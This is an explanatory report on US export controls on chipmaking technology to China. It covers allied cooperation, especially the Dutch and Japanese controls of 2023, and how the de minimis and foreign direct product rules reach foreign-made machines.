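# Allied compliance with US chip export controls and the risk that firms design out US inputs

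## Why can no one country control chip technology alone?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The chips matter because armed forces want them and because they train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. But American companies do not make all of the machines. Some essential ones come only from the Netherlands or Japan, and factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips. The policy therefore works only to the extent that other governments cooperate or US law can bind their companies.

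### Who makes what in a chip

A chip is a sliver of silicon that can carry billions of tiny switches, called transistors, wired together into circuits. Engineers design the circuits with specialised programs, called electronic design automation (EDA) software, and they usually license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms instead of drawing everything themselves. American firms dominate this stage. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from about 2021, puts the US share at 96% of EDA software and 52% of core circuit designs. Most of the remaining designs came from Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share of software and designs combined at 68% and the European Union's at 25%.

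The next stage is fabrication, which takes place in a factory called a fab. The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. One machine lays a film of material on the wafer, another covers the film with a light-sensitive layer, and a third prints the circuit pattern on that layer with ultraviolet light. Other machines carve the pattern into the film and polish the surface flat. The fab repeats these steps for each new layer, dozens of times in all. A plant then slices the wafer into chips, tests them and packages them. The process can take two months and thousands of steps, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an account from the American Society of International Law.

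CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used companies' revenues to calculate how the world market for most of these machines was divided in 2024. The figure for coating machines is Lin's and comes from the older data.

| Machine | What it does | Share of world sales, by suppliers' home country |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays down a thin film | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
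| Coating | Applies the light-sensitive layer | Japan 96% |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern with ultraviolet light | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching | Carves the pattern into the film | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Polishing | Flattens the surface | United States 60% |

ETO, the project that maintains the data behind most of these figures, assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the shares do not show where factories are located.

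Lithography, the step that prints a chip's features, is the tightest bottleneck. The newest method uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest features, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines for it. Each costs some $150 million. ASML in turn depends on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints, meaning inputs that chipmakers need and can get from very few places.

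The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), still matters a great deal. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC reportedly used it to make the seven-nanometre chips in Huawei's phones. Nanometre figures are names for chip generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones. ASML leads in DUV as well, though in Lin's data Nikon of Japan had 9% of the most advanced DUV type, known as immersion, and 43% of the less advanced dry type. In 2025 ASML was also the largest chipmaking-equipment company overall, with revenue of $27.5 billion. Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and one Japanese firm, Tokyo Electron, made up the rest of the top five in TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

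Japan is strong in less well-known parts of chipmaking. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sell nearly all advanced coating machines, and Japanese suppliers had 53% of the market for advanced photomasks, the stencils that hold the circuit pattern. American firms lead in etching overall, but a fab needs tools to etch both conducting and insulating materials. Lin found that US firms sold 84% of the tools for conducting materials, while Tokyo Electron sold 60% of those for insulating materials.

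Taiwanese companies hold over 78% of contract chipmaking (making chips that other firms design), according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on a Taiwanese government site. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are the leading makers of memory chips. According to Evertiq, South Korea and Japan each have 17% of the world's wafer fabrication, and the United States has 10%.

If Washington barred every American supplier from selling to China and no other government acted, Chinese fabs could still buy lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan. They would lose their main suppliers of etching and deposition tools, but Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers could fill part of the gap. Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market for etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024. Design software is the only step where American firms come close to a monopoly,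 and Lin points out that software and designs are easier to pass on than machines.

Before the major US export controls existed, Khan (2021) judged in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that any country, including the United States, would find it extremely hard to build the whole semiconductor supply chain at home. He thought the United States and a handful of allies had the advantage at nearly every step if they acted together. He advised putting joint controls on the chokepoints and not acting alone wherever another supplier existed.

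### What Washington restricted in October 2022

Before 2022, Washington mostly targeted individual Chinese companies, above all the telecoms firm Huawei. In September of that year Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, turned this into rules. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the rules as meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips of its own. The Bureau cited China's weapons programmes, military planning and human rights abuses, including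 the surveillance of its own citizens.

The rules work through licences, which are government permissions for particular exports. When an exporter applies, officials consider the item, the buyer, the destination and the intended use before deciding. A rule can also set a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse the licence unless there is a special reason to grant it.

CSIS sorts American controls into four kinds by what triggers the need for a licence. One kind, controls by item, covers products that meet a technical description on the Commerce Control List. Exporters may need a licence for these products, depending on the destination. In October 2022 the Bureau added high-end computing chips and certain chipmaking equipment to the list.

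The US controls exports by customer through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive supplies without a licence. Its weakness is that these organisations can restructure or sell parts of their business. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not add Honor to the list, so the new company could resume working with American suppliers, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

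Controls by use catch goods that appear on no list, if they are going somewhere the government worries about. Washington had previously kept this kind of control for weapons of mass destruction. The October rules extended it to Chinese fabs that make chips beyond certain thresholds:

- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, of 18 nanometres or less
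- NAND, the memory in storage drives, with 128 layers or more

Applications to supply a fab in China covered by the US controls face a presumption of denial if its owner is Chinese, while officials decide case by case if a multinational owns it. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix soon received one-year licences for their operations in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has since changed the controls' thresholds more than once.

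Controls on services restrict what people do, even when the goods involved can move freely. From 12 October 2022, American citizens and companies needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Support included servicing installed machines with maintenance, spare parts and software updates. Many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry resigned, or their employers dismissed or reassigned them.

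The October rules also used the foreign direct product rule to control some goods made outside the United States. Under that rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment. Under the separate de minimis rule, it claims authority over foreign-made goods whose share of controlled US content exceeds a set percentage.

Allied governments have far fewer of these tools. CSIS found that they can generally control exports by item, under national laws that predate the dispute, but that most have no close counterpart to the Entity List. Their controls based on end use mostly cover only weapons of mass destruction and military purposes. Many allies would therefore have lacked the legal authority to copy the US controls of October 2022.

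### Why officials expected the rules to weaken

China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40% in November 2022, an early effect of the US controls. Yet the Bureau had only "briefed and consulted" its allies on the rules, and American officials acknowledged that this was not enough. One told Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". JD Supra's *Export controls on chips to China* summarises an interview on 27 October 2022 in which Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau, explained why it went first. The Bureau thought that national security required the rule at that moment, while it was still negotiating similar controls with allies, particularly the Netherlands. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Estevez quoted Congress's finding that controls work best when several countries adopt them.

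Whether a country can act alone depends on what its export control is for. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for Congress, separates three purposes. A government loses little by acting alone if it wants to signal disapproval or keep its own companies out of a trade it finds objectionable. But if it wants to stop another country from getting the goods at all, other suppliers can defeat the control by selling them. The October rules plainly have this last purpose.

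War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, a commentary on the new rules, warned that foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to replace whatever American companies could no longer ship. Chinese buyers still spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, three years after the controls began. That was more than a third of world sales of $135.1 billion, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026), which draws on the industry body SEMI. No other country spent as much.

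A country that acts alone also loses export sales to foreign rivals, and foreign customers may start to regard its exporters as unreliable. Complaints about these losses are common, but their size is uncertain. Casey found few empirical studies of the overall cost, and an older survey of such studies put the direct losses from export controls at between 0.007% and 0.2% of US economic output.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

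States already had a forum for agreeing on such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its forty or so members keep common control lists of conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses, and each member enforces them through its own law. Most American allies built their export control systems on these lists and on three similar arrangements for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology.

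The Wassenaar Arrangement was poorly suited to the US aim of restricting chip exports to China. By its own account it makes decisions by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry to its control list. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* lists 42 participants, including Russia and Ukraine but not Taiwan, the centre of advanced chipmaking. Additions usually come only once a year, and CSIS estimates that a new item can take up to three years to get through even in favourable conditions. The founding document also provides that the arrangement will "not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a list aimed at China. Casey notes that members can still export a listed item as long as they notify the others, whereas in CoCom, the Western export control body of the Cold War, each government could veto another's exports of the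 most sensitive goods.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus even harder. In 2025 a Russian veto kept several items off the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. According to the peace research institute SIPRI, the EU and a growing number of states then adopted controls on those items by themselves. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes this as the European Commission's first such step without international consensus since the invasion. Members still updated the lists that year, the Arrangement's chair reported after the December 2025 plenary meeting. But nobody could expect the Arrangement to adopt controls designed to hold back one country's chip industry.

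So Washington approached the key governments directly, and in January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. This approach raises the question of how a government can win over allies whose companies stand to lose sales, and how much it can achieve through persuasion, offers, or threats to apply its own law to those companies' products.

Control also depends on how companies respond. *The United States Announces Export Controls* noted, three months after the rules came out, that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could develop equipment that does not rely on American technology and sell it to China beyond the reach of US law. This would be designing out, which means changing a product or supply chain so that it no longer contains or depends on a controlling country's inputs. If firms do this readily, each use of American leverage weakens it for the next time. But if the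 American parts are too good or too hard to replace, Washington can press its allies' companies for years at little cost to its own suppliers.

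## How does US law reach a machine built abroad?

A Dutch or Korean toolmaker that wants to stay beyond the reach of American law has to know which American inputs bring its machines within it. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company first works out whether its machine is "subject to" the regulations, meaning that the United States claims authority over it. If it is, the company then checks whether the particular sale needs a licence. The two steps are separate under *Part 734*, which defines the scope of American authority, so a machine can be subject to the regulations and still be sold without a licence.

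US export regulations cover all goods inside the United States and American goods anywhere else, such as an American pump in a Dutch warehouse. If a Dutch firm builds that pump into its own machine, the machine is a foreign product, and Washington needs another legal basis to control it. Such control is extraterritorial, meaning that a country applies it to goods made and sold outside its borders. The de minimis rule bases this control on what the machine contains, while the foreign direct product rule bases it on how the machine or its parts were made.

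### How much of the machine is American?

Under the de minimis rule, the manufacturer works out a percentage:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ selling price of the finished product × 100

For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made product falls outside the regulations if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10%.

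Only controlled American parts count, meaning those that would need a licence if sent on their own to the country where the machine is going, so the same machine can have a different American share for each destination. BIS also tells manufacturers to ignore licence requirements that depend on the buyer or the intended use, so a sale to a blacklisted Chinese fab does not raise the figure. American know-how used to design the machine does not count either, because the rule covers only what is exported with it. The manufacturer calculates the share itself and keeps the records. It values the parts at market prices where it builds the machine, and the machine at market prices where it sells it.

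A test of this kind is fairly easy to pass. A company whose machine is 27% controlled American parts by value can replace a few components and drop below the 25% threshold. On a machine that sells for $50 million, the controlled American parts would have to be worth more than $12.5 million for the rule to apply.

Some foreign-made goods are subject to the regulations however little American content they contain. A product with even one American component from the military or satellite lists is covered if it is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In October 2023 BIS extended this zero threshold to certain immersion DUV machines, so any controlled American content brought them under the regulations if the buyer would use them to make advanced processors.

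BIS does not apply the zero threshold if the country that first exports the machine has put that type of machine on its own control list. According to a note in *Part 734*, Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The zero threshold could therefore apply to Dutch machines for less than a year, until the Dutch government adopted its own control.

### How did someone make it?

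The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts in it. An item can be subject to the regulations because it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It can also be subject because the factory that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that factory, is a direct product of such technology or software. A tool built in Asia to American designs is enough. Testing equipment counts as essential.

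On its own, this would cover a vast range of goods, so BIS limits each version of the rule to certain products, destinations or buyers. The current regulations contain eleven versions, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's guide for exporters. BIS used one against Russia in 2022. Three steps matter most for chips.

The first came in August 2020 and was aimed at Huawei, whose entries on the Entity List BIS marked with a footnote. BIS (2022) later explained in guidance that the rule can cover anything made by one of the two routes above, including an unfinished wafer. It applies only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a company with that footnote is a party to the deal, or that the product will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. Because almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, a Taiwanese factory could no longer make chips for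 Huawei without an American licence, even chips that Huawei had designed itself.

In October 2022 BIS applied the method to advanced chips and computers that contain them. This rule depended on the chip's performance and destination rather than on who the customer was. A companion rule covers any item for use in a Chinese supercomputer, including items to repair or maintain it.

In January 2025 BIS extended the chip rule to the whole world in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also used that rule to claim authority over the trained parameters of some AI models developed abroad on controlled chips. As Timewell notes, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, though the text stayed in the regulations. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include China. According to *BIS Issues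 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on.

The step that matters most to toolmakers came in December 2024. BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying chipmaking equipment made outside the United States with American technology or components. In BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency created two new versions of the rule:

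- The equipment rule covers listed types of advanced chipmaking machines on their way to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
- The Footnote 5 rule covers a wider range of less advanced machines and parts, if the buyer is a Chinese organisation with that footnote on the Entity List. The text in force in August 2026 also covers any factory in China that makes advanced processors or DRAM, listed or not.

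Both rules now also cover a machine that merely contains something made in a factory with American-derived equipment. BIS had chips in mind. After studying supply-chain data, it concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that any chip, wherever it comes from, can be presumed to have been made with at least one of them. A toolmaker that finds a chip in its machine must treat it as a warning sign and, before shipping, resolve the doubt by showing that no American-derived tool helped to make, package or test the chip. Since modern chipmaking machines all contain electronics, the presumption covers practically every machine on the list.

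In December 2024, BIS also cut the de minimis threshold for these machines to zero if they contain an American chip. Previously, a toolmaker could stay outside the regulations by keeping American parts to a quarter of the machine's price. Now an American chip worth a few dollars is enough to bring the machine under them. BIS argued that a foreign machine that depends on American technology for a critical component should be treated like an American one. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would widen the test again.

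In September 2025 BIS applied the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which would also have extended the Huawei and Footnote 5 rules to those companies. BIS suspended the change in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Who is exempt?

BIS claimed jurisdiction over nearly every advanced machine in the world, then exempted most US allies from the licence requirement. Under the equipment rule in BIS's *Part 742*, a machine needs no US licence if the company that ships it is located in one of 33 named countries. The list includes the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and most of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A country off the list can still qualify through the matching exemption if it has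 equivalent controls of its own. BIS defines equivalence strictly. The country must have the machine on its control list and apply the same policy when it decides on licences.

BIS said it exempted the 33 countries from that standard because their governments belong to bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control the key equipment. Having that authority is little evidence that they had used it by then. Membership doesn't explain the list either, since South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar but was not exempted. The list looks more like a judgement about which governments Washington trusted to act.

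The exemption depends on where the shipping company is located, not on where the brand comes from. A Dutch toolmaker loses it on machines it ships from a plant in Malaysia, while a Korean toolmaker gains it by shipping from a plant in the Netherlands. This makes sense if the aim is to have a trusted government check each sale, because governments normally license the goods that leave their own territory. It also gives companies a reason to consider the exemption when choosing where to build. BIS excluded companies with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese firm cannot gain the exemption by buying a Dutch subsidiary and shipping through it.

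The exemption is also limited to machines that are subject to the regulations because of the equipment rule or the American-chip threshold. If controlled American parts make up more than 25% of a Dutch machine's price, the older claim applies and the machine is not exempt, even though the Netherlands is on the list.

### One machine, shipped from two countries

Suppose a company builds an etching machine of a type that the equipment rule lists and sells it for $10 million to a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced processors. The machine contains $1.5 million of American parts that would need a licence for China, $1.5 million of American parts that would not, and a $40 control chip from a factory in Taiwan. All the prices here are invented.

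The controlled parts come to 15% of the price. With the ordinary parts the figure would be 30%, but they do not count.

| Test | Shipped from the Netherlands | Shipped from South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis, 25% | 15%, so no claim | 15%, so no claim |
| Zero threshold for lithography | Not a lithography machine | Not a lithography machine |
| Zero threshold for American chips | Chip is from Taiwan | Chip is from Taiwan |
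| Huawei rule | Buyer does not have the footnote | Buyer does not have the footnote |
| Advanced-chip rule | Covers chips and computers only | Covers chips and computers only |
| Equipment rule | Covered because of the $40 chip, but exempt | Covered because of the $40 chip; licence needed unless Seoul has equivalent controls |
| Footnote 5 rule | Does not cover this type of machine | Does not cover this type of machine |

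The Dutch company needs only any licence its own government requires. The Korean company has to apply to Washington for a licence, and officials there start from a presumption of denial because the buyer is a Chinese-owned advanced fab.

If the machine in the example contained $3 million of controlled parts, the share would be 30% and both companies would need an American licence. If the buyer had the same footnote as Huawei, both might need one, because that rule has no exemption for allies. If the product were an immersion lithography machine, the lithography threshold would not apply to the Dutch company, because the Netherlands listed such machines in September 2024. The Korean company would have to check whether South Korea has listed the machine.

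The Footnote 5 rule applies if the company sells a simpler machine to a Chinese organisation whose Entity List entry carries that footnote. A Dutch company that ships from the Netherlands needs no American licence. South Korea is in a wider group of favoured countries, so a Korean company needs a licence only for a single category of equipment, and only if Seoul does not control it in an equivalent way. A Taiwanese company that ships from Taiwan needs a licence for the whole range of equipment.

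### Rules that follow people

A machine that passes all these tests can still be affected by the October 2022 rule on support for advanced chipmaking in China. The rule applies to "US persons", which means American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence to provide such support even if nothing they handle is subject to the regulations, so an American service company would need one to install or repair a purely Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese fab.

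A year later, BIS relaxed the rule for individuals by exempting Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a group of allied and partner countries. An American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker can therefore work on a Chinese order that Dutch law allows.

### What makes a foreign company obey?

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The best-known case under the Huawei rule involved Seagate, a disk-drive maker run from California, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. A later penalty on Applied Materials, over tools sent to China through South Korea, also fell on an American company. Fines are much harder to collect from a firm with no assets in the United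 States.

For such a firm the bigger threat is loss of supply. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from transactions involving American goods, software and technology. It issued one in 2018 against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order only after the company had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its leadership. A toolmaker under such an order would lose American components and design software, and chipmakers would hesitate to rely on it because it might not be able to get spare parts.

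According to the December 2024 rule, anyone who services, installs or upgrades a machine without knowing whether its original sale had the necessary licence also risks a violation. Customers therefore have their own reason to be careful, because a fab that buys a machine sold without a required licence may be unable to get it maintained.

This kind of enforcement works only on companies that need something American, so a toolmaker with no American suppliers, software or customers would have little to fear from it. BIS also depends on others for evidence. The manufacturer holds the records behind its de minimis calculation, and BIS officials investigating abroad are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

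An older objection of principle rests on international law, which ordinarily lets a state regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do. A state has narrower grounds for regulating acts abroad that threaten its security or directly affect it. A Dutch company that sends a Dutch machine to China does not fit easily under any of these grounds. A court in The Hague reasoned along these lines in 1982, when Washington tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The court ordered Sensor Nederland, which belonged to a Texas company, to deliver its goods despite the American ban.

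The US government argues that it may set conditions on technology it allows out of the country, and that companies accept those conditions when they use the technology. This is reasonable for a factory that buys American tools under licence. It is weaker for the December 2024 test, since a toolmaker may have bought an ordinary chip from a Taiwanese supplier without ever dealing with an American company.

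The European Union's 1996 blocking statute, written to counter this sort of claim, forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them sue for damages those laws cause. But it applies only to laws named in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran, so it does not protect a Dutch toolmaker from the chip controls. Adding the controls to the annex might not change much. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the annex, but the French oil company Total still left Iran to avoid losing its American business. BIS states in *Part 734* that complying with a foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with US law.

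### China's version

In October 2025 China adopted the same technique. Since April it had required licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. In October it added more elements and, for the first time, claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes. The threshold was 0.1% of the product's value, compared with 25% in the ordinary American rule. China also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, a provision that closely follows the foreign direct product rule.

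The claim over foreign products was due to start in December 2025, but Beijing has not yet enforced it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 its commerce ministry extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licences for the original seven elements remain in force.

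The pause ends on the same day as the American suspension of the rule on subsidiaries. If Beijing lets its rules take effect, the US and China could both claim jurisdiction over a European toolmaker's machine that contains a chip and a Chinese magnet. The American exemption for the toolmaker's country would not affect China's claim.

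## How was the Netherlands brought in, and where did it resist?

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale under US law. The Commerce Department audited the machine but found too little American content to meet the 25% threshold in the de minimis rule. Washington had no legal claim over the machine, so it had to persuade the Dutch.

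### The EUV licence that lapsed

In *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, Reuters described the US campaign based on accounts from people who knew about it. Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. In June 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House and received a copy of an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China obtaining the technology.

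By then the licence had expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and in January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to its new application. That month the US ambassador confirmed that Washington wanted to discourage such exports, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

The Netherlands needed no new law to block EUV exports to China. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. The foreign ministry's database shows that the licence expired, though some later accounts say the Dutch revoked it. By letting it lapse, the government avoided a public decision against China. The ministry said only that it had sovereign discretion over licences. ASML kept selling its older DUV machines to China and expected its sales there to grow in 2020.

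Washington was meanwhile considering a lower threshold for US content, which would have given it the legal claim it lacked. Four years later, it lowered the threshold for some DUV machines.

In December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted its own framework for chip technology exports and informed parliament in confidence. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described it publicly two years later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). Officials were to judge each application against three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The framework is the best evidence for the Dutch claim that they made their own security assessment, since it predates the American rules of October 2022 by nearly two years. But the cabinet adopted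 it a year and a half after Rutte's White House visit, so American arguments may well have shaped it.

### The understanding of January 2023

In the same letter, Schreinemacher called the October 2022 rules unilateral. She wrote that they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and American staff, and that her government was talking to Washington about unforeseen effects on competition.

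According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Washington wanted Dutch and Japanese companies to stop selling China advanced lithography equipment and not to backfill, meaning sell China substitutes for the machines that American firms could no longer ship. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

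In January 2023 President Biden met separately with Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida. On 27 January Dutch and Japanese officials met Jake Sullivan in Washington and reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding" because they had yet to settle some details. The governments published no text. The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs* quotes Rutte telling reporters that on such a sensitive topic "we only communicate in a very limited way". On 28 January ASML (2023) announced only that governments had made "steps" towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, including lithography.

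CSIS's sources confirmed that the deal covered both backfilling and lithography. What the Dutch received is less clear. When newspapers reported an agreement in December 2022, members of parliament asked what the country would get for limiting its exports, and the Dutch government (2022) referred them to a confidential briefing. CSIS regarded the secrecy as a concession, because the allies hoped it would make Chinese retaliation less likely. The United States had also restricted its own companies first, so it could argue that it was only asking for sacrifices it had already made. In December 2022 it put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which made it harder for a Chinese rival to replace ASML.

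Washington may also have threatened to use the foreign direct product rule, which would have taken decisions about ASML's exports away from the Dutch. Grimberg (2026), in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition*, argues that the Dutch gave in to avoid this. Grimberg, a Dutch air force officer, concedes that nobody has officially confirmed this account. The threat is plausible for early 2023, but press reports of it date mostly from 2024.

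### Where the Dutch drew the line

Schreinemacher announced the controls on 8 March 2023 in a second letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), which mentioned neither China nor the United States. She wrote that the Netherlands had concluded that it must control more equipment for security reasons, and that talks with international partners had supported this conclusion. The government would be "surgical" in choosing which machines to control, to avoid disrupting the trade in ordinary chips. She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia could block any proposal there, so the government would draw up a national list in parallel.

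When a member of parliament asked why the letter did not name China, the trade minister, Schreinemacher, replied that Dutch export control policy is "country-neutral". In the same answers (Eppink and Schreinemacher 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*), she rejected a fixed dividing line because the risk differs between transactions, even with the same country. She also denied that each licence would become a matter for international bargaining. Officials do consider the country of destination, however, so they can refuse a Chinese buyer under a rule that does not name China. The approach also had a commercial purpose. China had warned the Dutch about the controls, and Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that trade between the two countries had been worth €73 billion in 2021.

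The Dutch government published the regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, in its gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export certain lithography machines, some deposition equipment, and the related software and technology. It also covers EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern.

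For lithography machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, the list sets two technical limits. The first concerns the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of up to 1.35, which gives a calculated resolution of about 36 nanometres. A dry machine has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres. The limit is 45 nanometres, so the rule covers immersion machines but not dry ones. The Wassenaar list had the same limit but used a factor of 0.35 in the formula, which put immersion machines at 50 nanometres, outside the limit. The Dutch rule covered them by lowering the factor to 0.25.

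The second limit concerns overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The 2023 regulation covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. These included ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the slightly less accurate 1970i and 1980i, which Chinese fabs could also use for advanced chips.

The Dutch controls went less far than Washington had wanted. In June 2023 Reuters reported that the US sought to end all exports to six of China's largest chip factories, including SMIC's, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). The Dutch instead controlled types of machine and decided on each buyer themselves. They expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

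### Did the Dutch need Wassenaar?

The Netherlands and Japan both controlled items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023, although a 2026 CSIS commentary holds that they cannot. According to its full title, the Dutch regulation covers equipment not named in Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, the common European list that incorporates Wassenaar's. In July 2023, Japan added immersion lithography machines to its own list, also without a Wassenaar decision.

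The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS had guessed in early 2023 that they would use Article 4, which covers unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 suited the Dutch better because the minister could rely on broader security grounds and publish a list of machines, and under Article 10 other member states could then apply the same controls. She did not need a vote in parliament or the agreement of the other EU governments.

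The commentary would be more accurate if its point were about buyers, because the Dutch list has no counterpart to the US Entity List and Article 9 does not create one.

### What the delay cost

Almost eleven months passed between the American rules and the Dutch regulation, and Chinese fabs used the time to buy equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. By then the Dutch had announced their controls but not yet applied them, and Japan's were just starting. Some of the increase would have come anyway, because Chinese fabs were also expanding production of older chips, which ASML described as its main market in China.

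The 1970i and 1980i remained free of any licence requirement even longer. According to Domino Theory, Chinese chipmakers stockpiled both models in anticipation of American controls and now use them for their most advanced chips. They do this by multi-patterning, printing a single layer in several passes. Because these machines can work for many years if maintained, the delay kept weakening the controls after they began.

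ASML's annual reports put China at about 14% of its total sales in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Press reports often give a higher share, such as Domino Theory's 49%, which matches ASML's figure for machine sales alone in single quarters of 2024. The share rose in 2024 even though the newest DUV machines already needed Dutch licences, so Chinese customers were presumably buying mainly models that the rules still allowed. After each new rule, ASML told investors that it expected no material effect on its financial outlook. The company had lost all its EUV sales to China, but the DUV controls seem to have cost it little up to 2024.

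### A licence withdrawn early

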